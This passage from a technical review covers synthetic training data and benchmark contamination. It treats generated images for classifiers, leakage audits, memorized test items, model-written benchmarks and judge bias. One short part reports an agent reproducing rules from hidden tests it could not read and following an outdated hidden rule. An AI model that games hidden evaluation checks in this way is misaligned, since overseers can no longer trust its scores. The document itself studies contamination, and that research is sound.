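| 1.3 million generated images | 70.9 |
| 2.6 million generated images | 72.9 |
| 6.4 million generated images | 74.5 |
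| 13 million generated images | 76.0 |
| 1.3 million real images | 79.6 |
| 1.3 million real images plus generated ones | 79.9 |

A classifier trained on ten times as many generated images still scored 3.6 points lower than one trained on real photos. On smaller versions of the benchmark, classifiers trained on generated images matched those trained on real photos, but they needed 2.5 times as many images with 10 classes and 6.5 times as many with 100 classes.

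Yuan and colleagues trained the classifier only on generated images, but their generator depended on the benchmark's real photos at every step, so a developer without those photos couldn't repeat the experiment. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the benchmark's training images, wrote prompts from captions of those images, and started each generated image from an encoded real photo instead of random noise. On the 100-class version, all their changes together raised accuracy from 66.0% to 80.0%, and that last change alone raised it to 76.3%.

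Adding generated images to the real ones improved accuracy by 0.3 points on the original ImageNet test set and by 1.0 point on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of photos for the same 1,000 classes. Inflation would produce the opposite pattern, with a larger gain on the original test set. The classifier trained on 13 million generated images also beat the one trained on real photos at recognizing sketches (29.2% against 28.1%) and artistic renditions (41.0% against 39.4%). This advantage may well come from outside data, since Stable Diffusion had probably been trained on many drawings and paintings from the web, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs.

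These experiments from 2022 and 2023 all used generators trained on enormous amounts of outside data, so their results cannot separate the effect of generating images from the effect of that data. The newer work removes the outside data.

### How many generated images equal one real one

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, trained each generator from scratch on the same images as the classifier, which they call closed-set. They then compared adding generated images with adding more real ones. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photos in ten classes, starting from 5,000 real images.

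| Added to 5,000 real images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.2 |
| 5,000 generated | 81.5 |
| 5,000 real | 83.6 |
| 10,000 generated | 83.7 |
| 25,000 generated | 86.2 |
| 10,000 real | 87.3 |

Roughly two generated images did the work of one real image at first. The exchange rate then got worse, as 25,000 generated images did less than 10,000 real ones. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to results like these. If $n$ is the number of real images at the start, the number of generated images $g$ that would match $r$ additional real ones on CIFAR-10 is approximately:

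$$\frac{g}{n} \approx 0.88^{\,n/5000}\left(2.53^{\,r/n} - 1\right)$$

The exponent $r/n$ captures the diminishing returns. Starting from 5,000 images, the formula predicts that it takes about 6,700 generated images to match 5,000 real ones and about 24,000 to match 10,000. The paper's measurements show that both figures are too low. The formula fails more seriously at 25,000 starting images, where it predicts that 20,000 generated images match 25,000 real ones. In the experiment, 25,000 generated images gave 92.3% and 25,000 real ones gave 93.4%. Wang and colleagues describe their equations as rough empirical guidance without a theoretical basis, and the measurements in the tables are more reliable.

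On ImageNet-100, which has larger and more varied photos, each generated image helped far less than a real one. Adding 130,000 generated images to 26,000 real ones raised accuracy from 62.8% to 70.1%, slightly less than adding 13,000 real photos did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated images. On a measure of how much images within a class differ, real photos scored 2.09 and generated ones 1.17.

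Whether generators with outside training did better than closed-set generators depended on the dataset. On ImageNet-100, adding 130,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3 brought accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 70.1% for the closed-set generator. On CIFAR-10, the closed-set generator did better except when it was trained on only 500 images. Stable Diffusion produces good images of ships, but some show the inside of the ship, which is not how ships appear in CIFAR-10. It didn't help with classifying blood cells, because names such as "basophil" gave it little information about what to draw. A closed-set generator trained on 12,000 blood-cell images raised accuracy from 97.8% to 98.6%.

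Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping and cropping, provides part of the benefit of generated images with less computation. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a classifier trained without augmentation scored 85.0%. Adding one generated image per real image raised this to 90.5%, more than flipping alone (89.0%) or cropping alone (89.9%). Flipping and cropping together gave 93.4% without generated images, and adding generated images to both raised the score to 95.4%. Generated images therefore added 5.5 points without ordinary augmentation and about 2 points with it.

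### Four generators, four classifiers, six datasets

Wang and colleagues report consistent gains, whereas Kua and Song, who also exclude outside data, found both gains and losses. Kua and Song compared four kinds of generator. The variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses images and reconstructs them, and its output is blurry. The other three (DDPM, VP-SDE and flow matching) turn random noise into an image through many small steps, and their output is sharper. The four classifiers were ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2, which use local image filters, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin-T, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images and so tend to need more data.

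Their results on CIFAR-100 show how much depends on the classifier. All the classifiers below had the same 45,000 real images.

| Classifier | Real images only (%) | Plus VAE images, 1:1 (%) | Plus VP-SDE images, 1:1 (%) | Plus VP-SDE images, 8:1 (%) | Plus transformed real images, 1:1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| ViT | 58.7 | 59.0 | 63.1 | 72.0 | 61.3 |
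| Swin-T | 58.7 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 71.7 | 61.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 51.4 | 66.4 | 46.6 |

ConvNeXt-V2 gained 24.5 points with eight generated images per real one, but it still scored 10 points lower than ResNet-18 did with no generated images. On this benchmark, a developer would gain more from choosing the right classifier than from using any of the generators.

Kua and Song connect the pattern to their theory, which says that a classifier near its best possible accuracy has little left to gain. On CIFAR-10, too, ResNet-18 started highest and gained nothing at a ratio of eight to one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which every classifier is at least 99% accurate, nothing made much difference.

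The quality of the generator also matters, and Kua and Song found a practical way to measure it. They compared each classifier's error rate on real test images with its error rate on fresh generated ones, and recorded the largest gap. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 77 points for the VAE and 3 for VP-SDE. Generators with larger gaps tended to help less on five of the six datasets. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because the same test errors are used to calculate both the gap and how much a generator helped.

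The gap is useful because it measures only differences that affect classification. Wang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish real CIFAR-10 images from those of their own generator, and it did so with more than 98% accuracy. Under the general error bounds, a mismatch that large means that generated images are not guaranteed to help. Yet they did help, and an ordinary classifier's internal features for the two kinds of image largely overlapped. The traces that reveal an image as generated can be unrelated to the object it shows.

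### Why gains turn into losses

Synthetic images can help or hurt depending on the amount of real data. With 9,000 real images, a fifth of CIFAR-100, adding one VP-SDE image per real image raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 51.1% to 55.4%. With all 45,000, it lowered accuracy slightly. However, having less real data also makes the generator worse, because it learns from the same images. VP-SDE's gap on CIFAR-100 was 31 points when it learned from a fifth of the data and 8 when it learned from all of it. ConvNeXt-V2 accordingly gained only 2.4 points with 9,000 real images and 9.5 with 45,000, so small datasets do not always benefit most.

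Longer training explains some of the largest gains. Kua and Song kept the number of passes fixed, so higher ratios meant more updates. To check for this, they added transformed copies of real images in the same numbers, so that training lasted equally long. They report that these copies achieved most of the largest gains. At a ratio of one to one on CIFAR-100, the copies did worse than VP-SDE images for the three weaker classifiers and better for ResNet-18.

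On DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images, adding eight DDPM images per real one lowered ViT's accuracy from 77.6% to 72.6%, while adding eight VP-SDE images per real one raised ResNet-18's from 78.4% to 82.8%. Two-thirds of the real lesions belong to a single class, but Kua and Song generated equal numbers for all seven, so the class proportions in the training mixture no longer matched those in the test set. This mismatch can't be the main reason for ViT's drop, though, because adding transformed copies of real images in the same equal proportions raised its accuracy slightly. Kua and Song trained each generator only once per dataset and amount of data, so a difference between DDPM and VP-SDE may also reflect chance variation between training runs.

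The two closed-set studies disagree most directly about CIFAR-10. Adding one generated image per real one raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ResNet-110 from 93.4% to 95.4%, while Kua and Song's ResNet-18 fell from 94.9% to between 93.4% and 94.5%, depending on the generator. A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the difference, since the ResNet-110 eventually reached 96.4%, well above the ResNet-18's starting accuracy. The studies also used different generators and training recipes. Kua and Song acknowledge that a separately tuned DDPM produces far more realistic images than theirs, with an FID of about 3.2 instead of 11.0. Nobody has yet swapped the generators between the two set-ups, which would be the obvious way to test whether they account for the disagreement.

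### The retrieval objection

A generator trained on outside data may be unnecessary, because a developer could train a classifier on that data directly. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. If a developer wants more pictures of a particular aircraft, the collection probably contains some.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, ran this comparison on ImageNet and four other benchmarks, one each for textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. For the generated set, a language model wrote captions for each class and Stable Diffusion generated images from them. For the retrieved set, they searched LAION-2B for images whose captions contained the class name, or for images and captions with high CLIP similarity to it. From both sets, they kept the 30% of images in each class that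 best matched the label, then fine-tuned the same CLIP image encoder on each set separately.

Geng and colleagues found that training on 139,000 generated images raised a classifier's accuracy on aircraft from 64.9% to 68.7%, while training on the same number of retrieved photos raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved photos did at least as well as generated images on every benchmark, and the gap persisted when the researchers generated more images than they had retrieved. In some settings on ImageNet, cars and flowers, the generated images made the classifier worse. Their analysis suggests that generated images do less well because the generator leaves artefacts such as blur and distorts the details that distinguish one class from another. For example, a generated airliner can look convincing but have the wrong windows for its model, which makes it a poor example for a classifier learning to tell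 models apart.

Earlier studies had often compared generated images of the right classes with a general collection of real ones. That comparison credited the generator with selecting relevant subjects, which a search of real images can also do. Geng and colleagues removed near-copies of the test images from the retrieved real images. They describe no such step for Stable Diffusion's training data, so any leakage through the generator would have favoured the generated images, which still performed worse.

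Synthetic images can still be more useful than retrieved ones in particular cases. Geng and colleagues point out that retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data are secret, private or too large to download. Retrieval also works poorly when the collection contains few suitable images. In a medical study that they cite, a classifier trained on images from a Stable Diffusion model adapted to real medical images beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. Generators might also one day prove useful by producing combinations that appear nowhere in their training data, a possibility that Geng and colleagues recommend exploring.

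The objection does not apply to the closed-set experiments. Searching that generator's training data would return only images the classifier already has, so any accuracy gain from generated images comes from the generator's built-in assumptions about images or from the extra training. The closed-set gains are therefore clearer evidence for generation itself than the gains in the other experiments, although on varied photos like those in ImageNet-100 they are also much smaller.

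### Robustness and certified accuracy

Generated images have had some of their clearest successes in training classifiers to resist attacks, a harder test than labelling unaltered images. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice. On CIFAR-10, the usual rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a standard set of such attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by this measure. The usual defence, adversarial training, applies attacks to the training images and teaches the classifier to label the altered images correctly. It needs far more data than ordinary training.

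Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, generated the additional data with models trained only on the benchmark's own training set. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 66%, about 9 points above the previous best result without outside data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached about 71% with a newer generator. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well above 90%, so robust accuracy had much more room to rise, which fits well with Kua and Song's account of where generated images help.

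A classifier that survives every attack on the list may still fail against one that nobody tried. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by requiring a mathematical proof. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, a certificate guarantees that:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every change } \delta \text{ of size at most } \varepsilon$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and has a certificate for. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that generated images also improve certified accuracy.

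Leakage doesn't invalidate a certificate, which concerns one trained classifier and one image. The guarantee holds even if that image, or a copy of it, was in the training set, because the proof doesn't depend on where the image came from. But the average over a test set, like any benchmark score, represents new images only if the test images are independent of training.

CIFAR violates this condition even without generated images. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 have near-duplicates in the training set. Suppose a classifier can certify 40% of new images and all of the duplicated ones. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 would be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1, or 46%. Every certificate would be valid, but the total would overstate the classifier's certified accuracy on new images by 6 points.

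The duplicates can account for only a small part of the closed-set gains. The classifiers trained on real images alone had the same near-duplicates in their training sets, so duplicates could inflate the gain from generated images only on duplicated test items that those classifiers got wrong. On CIFAR-100 that is at most 10 points, while ConvNeXt-V2 gained 24.5. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 3.3 points, slightly more than the 3.0 that Wang and colleagues gained on the full training set. But for duplicates to explain that whole gain, a classifier with 93.4% accuracy would have had to fail on nearly every test image whose near-copy it had trained on, which is hard to believe. No such limit applies to Stable Diffusion, which may have learned from the test images themselves.

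## Audits of leakage between generated data and test sets

Test content can get into generated training data even when the generator has no outside knowledge. If a developer generates new examples from a whole dataset before setting part of it aside for testing, the new examples will contain information about the test items. This mistake occurred repeatedly in research on predicting premature birth.

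### Generating before splitting

The Term/Preterm Electrohysterogram database contains 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, of which 38 come from pregnancies that ended early. A program that always predicted a full-term birth would be right 87% of the time. To stop classifiers from settling on that answer, developers often enlarge the rare class with SMOTE, a method of over-sampling much simpler than an image generator. It takes the measurements $x_i$ from one recording, finds a similar recording $x_j$ in the same class, and places a new example at a random point between them:

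$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Suppose developers use SMOTE to raise the 38 preterm recordings to 262, the size of the other class. This adds 224 artificial recordings, each made from two real ones, so the average real preterm recording contributes to about 12 of them. The developers then run tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For each real preterm recording in the test part, the training parts will contain about 11 artificial recordings made partly from it. About 22 of the 26 preterm recordings in the test part will also be artificial. The test will mostly measure whether the classifier recognizes blends of recordings it trained on.

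Researchers at Ghent University examined studies that reported near-perfect predictions from this database. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), they reproduced the results of studies that had over-sampled before splitting the data, and used two artificial datasets to show how this error biases the scores. According to *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), the reproduction covered 11 papers, and over-sampling before cross-validation was the most likely cause of their optimistic results.

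*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores* also proposes catching such errors without repeating experiments, by checking whether the published scores are arithmetically possible. For example, a classifier tested once on each of 38 preterm recordings can detect 37 of them (97.4%) or all 38 (100%), but no rate in between is possible, so a reported detection rate of 99% must come from a different test set.

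Developers can avoid this leakage by splitting the data first and generating only from the training part. In ten-fold cross-validation, this means generating new data for each of the ten rounds. The same rule applies to a diffusion model trained on a hospital's scans.

### Generators that have memorized test items

Splitting the data correctly doesn't help if the generator had already learned the test items when the developer obtained it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes that memorization is pervasive in large image generators and that outsiders can extract the memorized images. According to *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), the researchers behind that extraction generated images and used a graph algorithm to pick out those most likely to be copies of training images. *Detecting, Explaining, and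 Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) reviews earlier work that found such models often reproduce a memorized image exactly.

To study the causes, the extraction team trained 16 smaller generators, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each image was therefore used to train about half the generators, and the team could compare those with the rest. These experiments show that generators can store and reproduce training images, but they do not show that any benchmark's test images have leaked this way.

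For text, there is direct evidence of memorized test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models, which are language models trained on a large body of text but not yet trained as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and compared the output with the rest of the test set. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all the options or context, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing didn't matter, but any paraphrase disqualified the match.

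| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

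Baidu's ERNIE model has reproduced benchmark items too closely for coincidence to be a plausible explanation. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order with their solutions, including the misspelling "examble" from the original. On OpenBookQA, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote matched the originals completely.

Even a rule this strict produces some false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having memorized it. The rule flagged 13 to 14% of that benchmark as leaked for each of the four models, and the report doesn't treat those matches as evidence.

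The rule also misses a lot of leakage. ERNIE's rate falls from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+, which reuses the same problems but has its own reference solutions. The model probably reproduced the original solutions, which don't match the new ones. According to the report, a rate of zero means only that its probe found nothing.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's drops by only 1.5 points. The recalculation is too harsh to estimate ability because it assumes that a model could solve none of the items it had memorized. With 96.3% of HumanEval marked wrong, the highest possible score is 3.7%, which ERNIE reached by solving every remaining problem. On GSM8K, the published figures imply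 that it answered 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. ERNIE may be able to solve such problems without having memorized them, or it may have memorized some of the others without writing them out.

Agents show weaker signs of the same problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents command-line tasks and scores the results with tests that the agents can't read. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from those hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on 1. The model may have guessed some of these rules. When asked to list its instructions for one task that involved harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the report replicates in part, provides better evidence. They edited a task so that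 it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule.

Developers generate training data much as the probe tests base models, by showing a model a few examples and asking for more. A developer who asked ERNIE for new programming exercises in this way could well receive HumanEval problems. The risk is probably lower when the prompt doesn't follow the benchmark's format, but the report includes no test of this.

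### Rephrased items and shared sources

Developers can also put test items into the generator's prompt, deliberately or because they haven't checked where their prompts came from. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) tested the effect of training models on reworded test items. The models matched GPT-4 on MMLU (academic knowledge), HumanEval and GSM8K. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, note that one of these models had only 13 billion parameters. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* argues that developers should treat rephrased items as contamination and remove them. Its detection tool found previously unknown contamination in widely used training sets.

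Using a benchmark's training questions as seeds for new ones, as MetaMath does, carries less risk of leakage because it keeps the test questions out of the prompt. But if the training set contains a near-copy of a test question, a generator that rewrites each seed ten times will produce ten more near-copies.

Angulo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leak by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. If so, they call the leak direct, even if the item reached the training data as a translation or paraphrase. If the training data contain only the item's source material, they call the leak derivative, and keeping the benchmark private doesn't prevent it. In their example, a private clinical-genomics benchmark is based on published case reports, so a model trained on those reports may recall the answers without having been trained on the questions.

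Derivative leakage matters especially for generated data because developers often use generators to turn web pages into questions and answers. If the benchmark's writers used the same page, the generator may independently produce the same question.

### Audits that search for shared text

Most audits of large training sets look for n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words or word pieces, that also appear in test sets. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had language models rewrite web pages as arithmetic problems, question-and-answer lists, tables, and tutorials. They flagged a generated document if it shared any 10-gram with any item in their 12 benchmarks. The worst combination of prompt and generator had 5,991 flagged documents out of 10,546,863, or 0.057%, which the paper calls negligible.

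To judge a benchmark score, developers need to know what share of the test items has leaked, which the percentage doesn't measure. The 5,991 documents could each match a different test item, or they could all repeat one stock phrase. Over 80% of the matches in the audited datasets involved three of the 12 benchmarks, so the share of affected items could be much higher on those three than on the rest.

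Niklaus and colleagues also found fewer matches after rewriting. The web pages had 841 flagged documents per billion tokens (pieces of words), and the rewritten versions averaged 735. The researchers take this as evidence that rewriting doesn't add to contamination. However, rewriting breaks up 10-grams, so the count would probably fall even if the new versions kept the content of every leaked question.

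Rewriting web text doesn't always lower the rate of flagged documents. REWIRE, an existing dataset in which a much larger model rewrote web text, had about 1,900 flagged documents per billion tokens, more than twice the rate for the web pages. Three other generated datasets had between 312 and 392 per billion. The audit doesn't establish whether REWIRE's matches came from its source pages or from text the generator had memorized.

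Copied text does not seem to explain why the generated data helped in these experiments. Falcon 3 and SmolLM2 produced the output with the fewest matches, and the models trained on their data had the two highest scores. Llama 3.2's output had the most matches, and training on it led to one of the lower scores. This comparison can't rule out other forms of leakage. It also can't rule out gains from practising the benchmark's format, since one of the prompts asks for word problems with worked solutions.

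Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, counted test items instead of documents. They trained a model partly on artificial speech to answer spoken questions. One dataset, Krist, was made from web pages that GPT-4o-mini had lightly rewritten. The other, Quest, paired questions from web pages with answers from GPT-4o. The team flagged a test item if its question and answer shared any run of 6 to 13 tokens with the text used to generate the speech. This is equivalent to searching for six-token matches, since every longer match contains one.

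One audit flagged matches for 4 of 1,000 items (0.4%) in Spoken-Web-Questions, 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) in Spoken-TriviaQA and 23 of 300 (7.7%) in Spoken-LLaMA-Questions. Some matches are plainly accidental, such as a question about the government of Germany that matched an article about an American pilot because both contained the phrase "in the 1920s and early 1930s". Others look genuine. For example, one test question asks for the thick, watery substance between the lens and the retina of the eye, and a Quest item defines "vitreous" in nearly the same words.

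Udandarao and colleagues then checked whether the flagged items had raised the scores. They compared accuracy after removing those items with accuracy after removing the same number at random, for four mixtures of training data on each of the three test sets. Only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, and they concluded that contamination had no major effect.

The results for Spoken-LLaMA-Questions are less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. In the significant case, the published figures imply that the model answered 18 of the 23 flagged questions correctly (78%), compared with 48% of the others. The other two models trained on Krist also did much better on the flagged questions, getting 16 and 17 right. The model trained on Quest without Krist got 14 right (61%), slightly below its accuracy on the rest. If the flagged questions were just easier, that model should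 have done better on them too. But the differences amount to only a few questions, and the team didn't run the same test on a model trained without any generated data.

### What the matching rules miss

The invented questions about bakery rolls and league teams have no more than three consecutive words in common, so none of these searches for shared text would match them. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore searched by meaning in the training corpus of Olmo 3, an open language model.

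Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, show how much the flagging rule affects results on the same questions. They sampled 513 MMLU questions and searched the web for each one. They flagged 13.8% under a rule that required both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams to appear in the search results. Counting any overlap would have flagged 40.7%. They also hid a wrong option or a word from each question, asked six models to restore it, and flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions per model. This last figure almost certainly includes some false alarms, because a good reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

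| Audit | What counts as a match | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niklaus and colleagues | A shared 10-gram | 0.057% of generated documents, at worst | Reworded items |
| Udandarao and colleagues | A shared run of six tokens | 0.4%, 2.5% and 7.7% of test items | Reworded items, and matches in recordings from the web |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | A complete item and its answer, word for word | 0% to 96.3% of test items | Items that a model has memorized but doesn't write out |
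| Reddy M and Karmakar, web search | Over 30% of a question's 8-grams, plus the correct answer | 13.8% of test questions | Pages that the search didn't return |
| Reddy M and Karmakar, hidden text | A model restores a hidden option or word | 72.5% of test questions | Items that a model knows only in other words |

None of these rules detects benchmark-adjacent data, which can cause what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination. They recommend changing names and numbers in the test items or adding irrelevant clauses, then reporting how far the score falls. A reported overlap of 0.057% shows that the training data contain few word-for-word copies of test items, but it doesn't measure paraphrases or examples that follow the same pattern as the test items.

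### Test items written by models

Generated text also enters benchmarks when a model writes the test. In a model-written evaluation, developers describe an ability or a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and a language model writes questions to test for it, usually along with the answers. Nearly a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review include such items, though the share among safety benchmarks may differ.

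Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, object that earlier methods, including one by Perez and colleagues, depend on existing benchmarks or on designs for a single task. They first tried asking GPT-4o mini directly for test questions. The questions were less varied than those in the human-written benchmarks MATH, MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag, and were more often ambiguous or paired with wrong answers. The model also had almost no control over difficulty. For questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the difficulty it aimed for and how often other models failed was 0.02, where 1 would be perfect control.

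The improved system, BenchMaker, has the model check each step of its work and then answer its own question several times. If its most common answer differs from the official one, the model compares the reasoning behind each and picks one. BenchMaker also rates each question's difficulty by the share of attempts that contradict the official answer, which raised the correlation to 0.42. But a question with a wrong official answer will also look difficult, so errors that the earlier checks missed could end up in the hardest section of the benchmark.

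Twelve models' scores on BenchMaker's version of MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.967 with their scores on the original. This is good evidence that a generated test can rank models much as a human-written one does, but weaker evidence about any single model, since one of the twelve could score several points too high without changing the correlation much.

Machine checking can be biased against harder questions. Yuan, Feng and colleagues had Qwen-Plus judge the questions in MATH, which they assumed to be sound. The model gave harder questions lower marks, apparently because they required longer analyses with more chances for error. The researchers then adjusted the marks for the length of the analysis.

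BenchMaker's developers suggest using it to write new tests that no model has trained on, and also to write training data. The tests won't be new if the generator has memorized an old benchmark and reproduces its items. If the same generator writes both the tests and the training data, they will share its style and mistakes, even if no item appears twice.

### One model family as teacher and grader

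For open-ended questions, developers often have a language model grade the answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies cases where the grader is related to the model that generated the training data. Suppose one model is trained on text from generator A and another on text from generator B, and both answer the same questions. If A judges the answers and picks the first model's 60% of the time, while B picks them 45% of the time, the 15-point difference can't reflect the quality of the answers, because both judges read the same ones.

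In the paper's experiments, each judge clearly favoured its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for certain kinds of question. It was also hard to detect, especially where the grading was subjective. Removing duplicates from the training data wouldn't help, because the bias can arise without any overlap between training and test items.

In the speech study by Udandarao and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the answers in the Quest training data, and GPT-4o-mini later judged the finished assistants' text responses. An assistant whose earlier training included Quest won 47.4% of its comparisons with a reference model, and one without Quest won 44.3%. Some of that 3.1-point gain may reflect a bias in GPT-4o-mini toward answers in the style of its own model family. Quest also raised multiple-choice accuracy from 40.7% to 47.9%, and this bias cannot explain that gain because the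 scoring used fixed answers.

A related problem can affect safety filters even when the scoring uses fixed labels. Suppose a model labels both the training and test prompts, and wrongly marks every question about medication doses as harmful. A filter trained on those labels will learn to block such questions, and the test will count each blocked question as a success. People would have to label the test prompts independently to expose the error.

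## Experiments on how generated data inflates benchmark scores

An audit can find test content in training data without showing that it raised a model's score. To measure the effect, researchers train two copies of a model that differ only in the added data, then test both on the benchmark and on a second test of the same ability. What this experiment can show depends largely on the second test.

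### The Inflation Score

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (2026), propose a measure for these experiments, the Inflation Score. Let $B$ be a model's accuracy on the benchmark and $H$ its accuracy on a held-out set chosen to test the same capability. The score is the change in the gap between them when developers add the data in question:

$$\text{Inflation Score} = (B_{\text{added}} - H_{\text{added}}) - (B_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{base}})$$

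In a hypothetical example, the added data raise benchmark accuracy from 60% to 75% and held-out accuracy from 58% to 61%. The gap between the two grows from 2 percentage points to 14, so the Inflation Score is 12.

The formula subtracts the baseline gap because two tests of the same ability are rarely equally hard. If a model scores 60% on the benchmark and 45% on a harder held-out set before training on the added data, that data didn't cause the 15-point gap. But the subtraction can't correct for a held-out set on which the model already scores 98%, because that score has little room to rise and real improvement would look like inflation. A held-out set so hard that the model can only guess causes the same problem.

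The score is also noisy because it combines four measured accuracies. If each test has 1,000 questions and we treat the four accuracies as independent, the margin of error in the hypothetical example is about 6 points either way. Using the same questions before and after training usually narrows this margin, but chance differences between training runs widen it.

### Imitating a benchmark without copying it

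Thankaraj and colleagues use "benchmaxxing" to mean training on benchmark-adjacent synthetic data that doesn't contain the test set. They compared this with training on the test set itself, using models of several sizes, and report that benchmark-adjacent data can inflate a score as much as the test items do. They give no figures in the abstract and don't say there whether this happened at every size or only in the worst case. If it is common, a developer could remove every copy and paraphrase of the test items from the training data and still get equally inflated scores.

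To test what the models had learned, the team built Factory-GSM, a version of the school-arithmetic benchmark GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the story's surface details. For example, a problem about a bakery that packs 12 rolls to a box might become one about a machine that packs 12 bolts to a carton. A model that has learned to divide and keep the remainder should be able to solve both. The benchmaxxed models did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which the team takes as a sign that they had learned shortcuts that work only on the benchmark.

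A lower score on a rewritten test is not enough to show that generated training data inflated the original score, because the rewrite may be harder for every model. The drop should be compared with that of a model trained without the added data. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a framework for rewriting math word problems, is designed to keep each problem about as hard as the original while preserving the calculations and the answer. People checked the versions it released. The paper also criticizes earlier rewrites for typically keeping the facts of each story and the relations between them. A model could solve those rewrites while still relying on the original problem.

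Coding tasks show a similar pattern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes Lo and Lo's MaxxBench, a benchmark on which models that do well on familiar tasks do much worse when the requirements or starting code change slightly.

Thankaraj and colleagues also audited 46 open-weight models, whose developers publish the finished model but often not its training data, and found patterns similar to those in their experiments. The audit is weaker evidence about causes because an outside auditor has to infer from the scores what each model trained on, which the team already knew in the experiments. The team reports that imitating a benchmark and training on its test items can produce equal inflation, so an auditor cannot tell from the size of the inflation which of them happened.

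Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, looked for traces of training on benchmark-oriented data inside the model. They trained a language model of about 0.6 billion parameters from scratch under several conditions. In one, they kept a random tenth of the first half of the data and repeated it ten times. In another, a larger model rewrote the first half in plainer and more common forms. Zou and colleagues describe both conditions as simplified stand-ins for the effects of benchmark-oriented data, and neither targets an actual benchmark.

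One of the paper's internal measures is the share of the model's weight matrices whose statistics fall in a range associated with good training. After 20,000 steps, this share was 81.7% with ordinary data and 79.9% with repeated data. Changing only the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of each training adjustment, lowered it to 57.6%. Because the measure changes so much more with a routine setting than with heavy repetition, it would be hard to use as evidence of benchmaxxing in somebody else's model.

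### Searching a training corpus by meaning

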